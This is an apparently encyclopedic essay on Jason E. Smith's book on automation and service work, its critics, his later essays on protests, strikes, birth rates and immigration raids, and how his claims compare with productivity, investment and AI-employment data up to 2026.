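Non.copyriot's reviewer objects that finance is productive too. The Greek economist John Milios and his coauthors argue that a bank uses labor to produce a service and sells it at a profit, like any other company. Smith answers that revenue is not the same as new value, and that the bank's profit has to come from surplus value produced elsewhere. Data can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as value.

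The same reviewer complains that Smith ignores capital productivity, or how much output firms get from their machines. This is a fair point about the arithmetic. If better equipment let firms cut the capital in the example from 500 to 400, a surplus of 50 would yield a profit rate of 12.5 percent instead of 10. Smith mentions cheaper machinery as one of the forces that can hold profits up, but gives it little attention.

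The Marxist economist Anwar Shaikh, whom Smith discusses, poses a related challenge. Shaikh attributes the American boom of 1982 to 1997 largely to lower wages and a steep fall in interest rates, which left firms with more of their profits. Smith replies that Shaikh measures productivity only in industry, when four out of five American workers are employed elsewhere, but this reply doesn't address the fall in interest rates.

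### Aaron Benanav's rival explanation

Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work* came out at almost the same time, and several reviewers treated the two books as a pair. Like Smith, Benanav thinks that predictions of a jobless future mistake stagnation for rapid technical progress, and he cites weak productivity, low investment and share buybacks. He ends with the same quotation from Boggs that Smith used in 2017.

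He explains the stagnation differently. Manche and Carbonell (2022), in *Repoliticising the future of work*, trace his account to the historian Robert Brenner. After the war, the United States shared its technology with Japan and West Germany to strengthen them against the Soviet bloc. Efficient new producers entered the world market while less efficient ones stayed, so industry could make more than it could sell. Competition drove down profits, then investment, and then the growth of output. An industry adds jobs only when its output grows faster than its productivity, so employment suffered even though machines were improving slowly.

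In 2017 Smith had mentioned both overcapacity and unproductive labor without choosing between them, but in the book he chooses unproductive labor. The two can coexist, since a firm in a crowded market will spend more on salespeople. But if overcapacity is the problem, as Benanav argues, growth might recover if weak manufacturers closed or a new industry took over from manufacturing. On Smith's account, even a manufacturing revival would require more unproductive labor, because someone would have to sell the extra goods.

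The Brooklyn Rail's reviewer finds Benanav's book more cogent because it sticks to a single explanation, although the magazine helps to publish the series that includes Smith's book. The reviewer thinks Smith is best on theory, but still doubts that overcapacity explains much, since capitalism has had it in good times as well as bad. In the *Los Angeles Review of Books* review essay *Why Has Capitalism Run Out of Steam?*, Dominique Routhier predicted that Smith's book would prove the most lasting contribution to the debate.

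Smith and Benanav both reject the Keynesian remedy. Horgan questions Benanav's rejection, citing Alexis Moraitis and Jack Copley, who argue that governments did not direct their borrowed money toward ordinary people's purchasing power. The same doubt applies to Smith. He says that public spending only redistributes surplus value, but he also says that factories ran far below capacity after 2008. A Keynesian would answer that public spending can put idle workers and machines to use, which increases the total. Smith's best reply is that US government debt rose from 31 percent of national output in 1981 to over 100 percent before the pandemic, yet growth did not return to its postwar pace. His claim that the private economy is still shrinking relative to the whole does not fit his own statement that government spending peaked in 2010, at 43 percent of output.

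Manche and Carbonell think Smith and Benanav exaggerate the spread of insecure work and underemployment. In France, the share of employees' jobs with permanent contracts fell only from 86.4 percent in 2007 to 84.6 percent in 2017, and platforms such as Uber employed very little of the workforce in rich countries. This objection is stronger against Benanav, who uses France as an example, than against Smith, who writes mainly about low pay in the United States. But the number of Americans working part time because they could not find full-time work fell from about 9 million in 2010 to just over 4 million at the end of 2019. Smith does not seem to have answered this objection.

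### Low wages and scattered workers

Smith's last chapter argues that automation in some parts of the economy discourages it in services. Workers who lose their jobs to machines look for service work, and their numbers hold wages down. An employer who can hire a cleaner, guard or delivery driver cheaply has little reason to buy a machine that may take years to pay for itself. Marx noticed that it was cheaper to have destitute women pull canal barges than to replace them. Smith concludes that full automation is impossible "in a social formation founded on wage-labor", a line that Manu V Mathew, in a review on MR Online, calls the crux of the book.

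"Impossible" is too strong, because the argument depends on the price of machines. If a machine costs less than the lowest wage anyone can live on, a surplus of workers no longer protects the job. Smith also argues that many badly paid jobs are hard to mechanize at any price. The Brooklyn Rail's reviewer admires his pages on this, which give the example of lifting and bathing a sick patient without causing bruises. People call such work unskilled because workers learn it at home rather than at school.

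He also blames slow productivity growth for stagnant wages. When output per hour rises quickly, employers can raise pay without giving up profit, as they did after the war. When it barely rises, every raise cuts into profit. By his own figure, though, productivity rose by about a quarter between 1973 and 1990 while most workers' hourly pay hardly rose, so the gains, though smaller than before, went mostly to others. Smith knows that unions lost ground, with membership falling from about 20 percent of employees in 1983 to 10 percent in 2019, but he thinks their defeat had material causes that go back to the 1960s.

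Industrial machinery once made jobs more alike. Workers who differed in skill, sex or region did similar work in the same enormous plants, which made it easier for them to see themselves as one class. Service jobs differ widely and are spread over many small workplaces. Smith includes hospitals among these workplaces, which is odd because a large hospital may employ thousands of people under one roof. The description fits shops, restaurants and home care much better.

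Teachers are his main exception, because their strikes leave parents without childcare. Mathew objects that the pandemic closed the schools anyway and let technology companies introduce remote lessons and constant monitoring of teachers. Smith was still citing teachers as hard to replace in November 2020, after months of remote lessons, and with reason, since those lessons don't look after young children while their parents work.

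Smith sees no comparable source of strength for most other service workers. He tells Tony Smith that he is pessimistic only about a revival of the old labor movement, and he finds promise in the French Gilets Jaunes and the American protests of 2020. The Brooklyn Rail's reviewer says he only sorts such protests into types. Benanav spends his closing pages on a society of shared abundance and democratic planning. Jason Smith offers no such picture and expects workers to "grope their way toward something new".

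## Later writing, and how the book's claims have fared, 2021 to 2026

Smith's next long essay for the *Brooklyn Rail*, *The American Revolution* (2021), came out eight months after the book and took its title from Boggs. Smith argues that the protests of May and June 2020, which followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd, were a working-class revolt that Black workers led and workers of other races joined.

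### Protests and strikes

Part of his evidence is geographical. The Los Angeles riots of 1992 took place mainly in poor Black and Latino neighborhoods. In 2020 the fiercest early clashes in the city were downtown and in the mostly white Fairfax District, and they soon spread to wealthy Santa Monica. Unemployment around Los Angeles had just risen from 4 to 20 percent, while people with jobs in warehouses and meatpacking plants had to go to work and risk infection. Smith thinks protesters connected the police killing with a government that seemed ready to let huge numbers of people die for the sake of the economy.

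Smith gives no figures on who took part. A Civis Analytics poll, which the *New York Times* reported in July 2020, found that people earning over $150,000 were the income group most likely to have protested. He could answer that he means the riots of the first week, before the middle class joined in large numbers, but he has no data on the rioters' jobs or incomes either.

The essay also extends the book's account of service work to race. Jobs in the big factories were similar enough to bring Black and white workers together, though Black workers got the worst ones. When car plants automated, Black workers lost their jobs first. The service economy then sorted people by race and sex, and many Black women ended up in low-paid care work. White workers' position has since worsened too. Smith expects this to lead some of them to join Black workers in revolt and others to cling to racism. That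 may be true, but his explanation allows for both reactions and gives no basis for predicting which will prevail.

Smith blames the movement's defeat less on police and troops than on its new allies among Democratic politicians, charities and activist groups, who separated good protesters from bad ones and moved the conflict into city council meetings. Many of the officials in charge were Black, and 21 of the 50 largest cities had Black police chiefs. He notes that the revolt hardly touched workplaces, and he expects workplace struggles soon, most likely as wildcat strikes, which workers start without their union. In January 2023 the *Los Angeles Review of Books* ran *Abolition After the George Floyd Rebellion*, a review by a Jason E. Smith, probably the same writer, of a study of the same protests.

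Social media users named October 2021 "Striketober". The strikes that drew attention that fall were mostly ordinary, and the best known was by 10,000 workers at the tractor maker John Deere. In *"Striketober" and Labor's Long Downturn* (2021), Smith argues that these strikes were not a strike wave and that the old labor movement is unlikely to return.

The number of strikes recorded depends partly on which stoppages are counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes only those involving at least 1,000 workers, and it counted eight in 2020. Payday Report, a labor news site, counted about 1,200 because it also includes small walkouts, such as twenty people leaving work for a few hours. Smith prefers the official measure because he thinks the number of workers on strike matters more than the number of strikes. He uses 1949 and 1974 for comparison. The bureau has since published a figure for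 2023, when autoworkers, actors and hospital staff walked out.

| Year | Large strikes | Workers involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 262 | 2.5 million |
| 1974 | 424 | 1.8 million |
| 2020 | 8 | 27,000 |
| 2023 | 33 | 459,000 |

Smith gives a figure of 20,000 strikers for 2020, a little below the bureau's count, but the difference hardly matters. About one worker in 25 went on strike in 1949 and about one in 350 in 2023. Strikes recovered more strongly than he expected but remained far below the postwar level. Unions called the biggest strikes, whereas he had predicted wildcat actions.

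He attributes the decline to the long economic slowdown. When profits and output are rising, employers compete for workers and are reluctant to stop production, so strikes tend to succeed. The conflict sharpens when profits start to fall and employers try to take back what they gave. Smith reckons that strike waves used to come about every 25 years, so another should have come around 2000. None did, because there had been no real boom since the early 1970s. Meanwhile, workers moved from huge plants into scattered service jobs. He accepts that Reagan and other politicians attacked the unions, but asks why the attack worked.

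The historian Nate Holdren (2022), in *Strikes do not rise and fall with the rate of profit*, agrees that Striketober was not a strike wave but attributes labor's decline to institutional changes that restricted unions. Some of the history supports him. The sit-down strikes that built the autoworkers' union came during the Depression, when profits were terrible. The unionized share of American workers began to fall after 1955, in the middle of the boom. Smith uses this early decline against people who blame Reagan, but it is just as much a problem for his own theory. Canada had a similar slowdown in productivity after the 1970s, but about 30 percent of its employees still have union contracts.

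The share of workers in unions is much lower in the United States. White (2026), in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, puts it below 10 percent overall and at around 6 percent in private companies. So far, Smith has been right that the old movement would not come back.

Smith was wrong about the recovery from the pandemic. In late 2021 he denied that the labor market was tight, pointed to a weak jobs report for September and dismissed hopes of a "Biden boom" as fantasy. Employment had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the summer of 2022, and unemployment fell to 3.4 percent in early 2023. Inflation did offset much of the rise in wages, as he had said.

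### Births and the supply of workers

In *After the Wave, Winter* (2024), published three and a half years after his book about an economy with more workers than good jobs, Smith asks what happens when workers become scarce. He begins with falling birth rates. A population needs slightly over two children per woman to replace itself, and South Korea's rate had fallen to 0.72. Governments worry that fewer workers will have to support more retired people.

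They also worry about growth. An economy's growth rate is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour. If hours fall by 0.5 percent a year and output per hour rises by 1 percent, output grows by only about 0.5 percent. Immigration can add workers, but Smith expects right-wing populists to resist it, so governments are left hoping for a leap in technology.

Marx thought capitalism had escaped this problem. In its early days, employers could expand only by hiring more people or making them work longer, so the size of the population limited growth until machinery removed that limit. When English farmers ran short of laborers in the 1850s and had to pay more, they bought machines rather than wait sixteen years for a new generation to grow up. The workers they no longer needed then had to compete for the remaining jobs. Marx called this pool of spare workers the industrial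 reserve army.

Smith points out that this solution requires work that machines can do. Most new jobs in rich countries are in services such as care, where companies have to hire to expand. The essay's most original question, which he leaves open, is whether rich economies are therefore becoming limited again by the size of their populations, as they were in what Marx called the "infancy" of capitalism.

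The poet and critic Jasper Bernes noticed this in *Population and Economy* (2024), a comment the magazine published that November. He thinks slow growth and weak demand for labor cause people in rich countries to have fewer children, not the reverse. Employers also have a large reserve of workers in the people around the world who have no formal job. Bernes suspects that much of the worry about birth rates is about immigration. But a hospital in Japan can use workers from this reserve only if the government lets them in, so his answer depends on the same politics that Smith expects to be an obstacle.

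The second half of Smith's essay tries to explain why birth rates remain high in Nigeria. The historian Adam Tooze had written that educated Nigerian women with access to contraception choose large families. Smith thinks this is because of how people earn a living. Only 12 percent of working Nigerians earn a wage. The rest mostly trade, repair things or sell in the street, and as many as fifteen million children under fourteen work. In such households, a child soon brings in income. European families in cottage industry had many children for the same reason, and had fewer once schooling and factory wages made children an expense.

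José Tapia replied in the same November issue with *On Demographic Decline, World Population, and World Prospects for the Twenty-First Century*. Tapia argues that Smith says too little about migration, which has determined whether the populations of many countries grow or shrink. He also thinks Smith ties falling births too closely to women taking jobs. In the United States, fertility rose slightly between the early 1970s and the 1990s while women were entering the workforce.

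Tapia mainly criticizes Marx, whose remarks on population he calls inconsistent and of little use today. In one passage Marx expects higher wages to make the population grow, and a few lines later he expects misery to do the same. Tapia reads him as predicting that the working population would keep growing as long as capital did, which has not happened in Japan.

In *Brief Responses* (2024), Smith replies that he had treated migration as a central political question and that his claim about women's work covered only the years from roughly 1960 to 1980. He agrees that Marx lacked a theory of population, but distinguishes this from a theory of how capitalism produces more workers than it employs. Smith is right that the passage Tapia relies on applies only if the mix of machines and labor stays the same, and that Marx drops this assumption in the next part of the chapter. The condition appears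 in Tapia's own quotation.

Smith then adds a case from *Capital* that he had left out of the essay. Ireland lost about a third of its people to famine and emigration between 1846 and the mid-1860s. Landlords merged small farms and turned cropland over to cattle, so the need for labor fell even faster than the population. Marx therefore found as many surplus workers as before, even though the population loss should have made rural workers scarce and better paid. This is good evidence that a shrinking population need not help workers. It doesn't settle Smith's own question, because nursing homes can't reduce their need for labor as landlords did by switching from crops to cattle.

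Smith did not respond to Tapia's warning that forecasts for single countries are very risky. His essay opens with the prediction that Nigeria will have more people than China by 2100. In new projections published the same month, the United Nations estimated that Nigeria would have about 480 million people in 2100 and China about 630 million.

### Los Angeles in 2025, and what Smith has said about AI

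*Heat Map* (2025), the most recent essay on Smith's *Brooklyn Rail* contributor page in spring 2026, is also about immigration. In June 2025 federal agents raided a clothing company and a Home Depot parking lot in the Los Angeles area, crowds fought back, and President Trump sent in the National Guard. About 30,000 people, by the mayor's count, attended the peaceful "No Kings" march on June 14. By the city's estimate, 500,000 had marched for immigrants' rights in 2006. Smith attended the 2025 march and noticed that its route avoided the detention center where the arrested workers were held. He describes the march as in effect a demonstration against the earlier, rougher protests.

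Smith argues in the essay that the raids divided Trump's supporters by economic interest. Retired and self-employed voters lose little when the government deports workers, but farms, hotels and builders can't operate without those workers. In California's Central Valley, growers reported that up to 60 percent of their laborers stayed home. Trump paused raids on farms, restaurants and hotels, then reversed himself within days. The pause is strong evidence for Smith's view. It also supports the book's argument, since these industries depend on low-wage workers whom nobody has managed to replace with machines.

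Smith writes that technology companies need data more than cheap labor, and the government had plenty of it to offer. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had opened up tax, benefit and immigration records that agencies used to keep separate. Immigration officers could now see people with deportation orders on a phone map, the "heat map" of the title, and the software company Palantir had a contract to improve such tools. Smith mentions artificial intelligence here as a way to process the merged records.

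He uses this to explain why demonstrators burned five driverless Waymo taxis. The cars carry dozens of cameras, and police have used their recordings, so he thinks people attacked them as a kind of police car. He admits the cars may just have been nearby. An empty car that will not drive into a crowd is also easy to burn, and he quotes none of the people who burned them. Surprisingly for a writer on automation, he does not mention the taxi drivers whose work these cars do.

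The contributor page also quotes a short passage about AI by the journalist Robin Kaiser-Schatzlein (2022), which is easy to mistake for Smith's own opinion. It says that AI and automation are already common at work and have not replaced workers, only helped to "manage declining working conditions". The passage comes from *Life as a trucker has devolved into a dystopian nightmare*, an essay that first ran in the *New York Times*, about truckers who work long hours for low pay while cameras check their eyes for signs of fatigue. Kaiser-Schatzlein was writing in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A footnote number after the passage suggests that Smith quoted it in a piece for the magazine between his essays of December 2021 and July 2024, but the page doesn't name the piece.

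Smith has commented only briefly on AI since ChatGPT was released. In the 2024 essay on birth rates, he doubts that AI will raise productivity enough to make up for missing workers. He cites Robert Gordon's view that technology has stagnated, and points to the growing need for nurses and carers, whose work is hard to speed up. There is no public record of his opinion of the AI systems of 2026. The book about art around 1980 that ArtCenter mentioned in 2024 does not seem to have come out.

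### The claims of 2020 against the data

When Smith finished *Smart Machines and Service Work*, he thought no sweeping technological change was near. He was wrong about the technology itself. By the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Smith called the inventions of the early 2000s "toys, not tools", a description that does not fit these systems.

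But the book was mainly about technology's effect on the whole economy, where a large gain in one kind of work may barely show. Suppose an activity takes up 5 percent of all working hours and AI cuts the time it needs by half. The economy can then produce the same output with 2.5 percent fewer hours. If the change takes five years, it adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth during those years and nothing afterward.

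Productivity has grown faster than Smith expected. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in private business outside farming has risen by roughly 2 percent a year since the end of 2019, and by more than 2 percent in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the pace of the 2010s. But Smith was right that nothing like Automation 1.0 was about to begin. At 2 percent a year, output per hour doubles in 35 years, compared with 25 at the postwar pace.

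It is much less clear that AI caused the improvement. The figures swung widely in the pandemic, jumping in 2020, when restaurants and hotels laid off workers whose measured output is low, and falling in 2022.

Smith's claims about investment have held up less well. He described companies that spent their profits on buying back shares because new equipment would not be profitable. In 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment, roughly four times what they spent in 2020, and much of it went into data centers. The spending adds less than its full amount to US output, because companies import much of the equipment. If a company spends $100 on a server and $70 of that pays for foreign parts, only $30 counts as American production.

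The boom is also narrow. Total business investment, before depreciation, was between 13 and 14 percent of national output in 2019 and about the same in 2025, so other investment must have shrunk as a share as spending on computing grew. Smith could reply that most of the economy still lacks profitable things to invest in, and that technology companies' profits, like those of banks in his account, are a share of surplus value produced elsewhere. Even if he is right on both points, investment by the country's largest companies is no longer depressed.

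Smith's claim that most service jobs resist mechanization has to be judged separately for different kinds of work, because he counts bookkeeping and customer support as services as well as nursing. For office work, the claim now looks doubtful. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, studied payroll records for millions of American workers from ADP, a company that processes pay for employers. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where they use it as an aid.

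Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring came at the same time. The Stanford researchers account for this by comparing workers within the same company, which removes the effect of anything that hurts the whole company. They also get similar results when they exclude technology firms. A company short of money might still have cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI, so the study is strong evidence but not proof. Its findings fit Smith's 2017 guess that AI would reach office work first.

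Hands-on services have mostly gone the way he expected. No machine on the market can lift and bathe a sick patient without help, and the Stanford study found that the number of young health aides grew rather than fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures show that the US economy added only about 181,000 jobs in 2025. Health care added roughly 400,000, so the other industries together lost jobs. Driving is an exception, since Waymo's cars already give hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.
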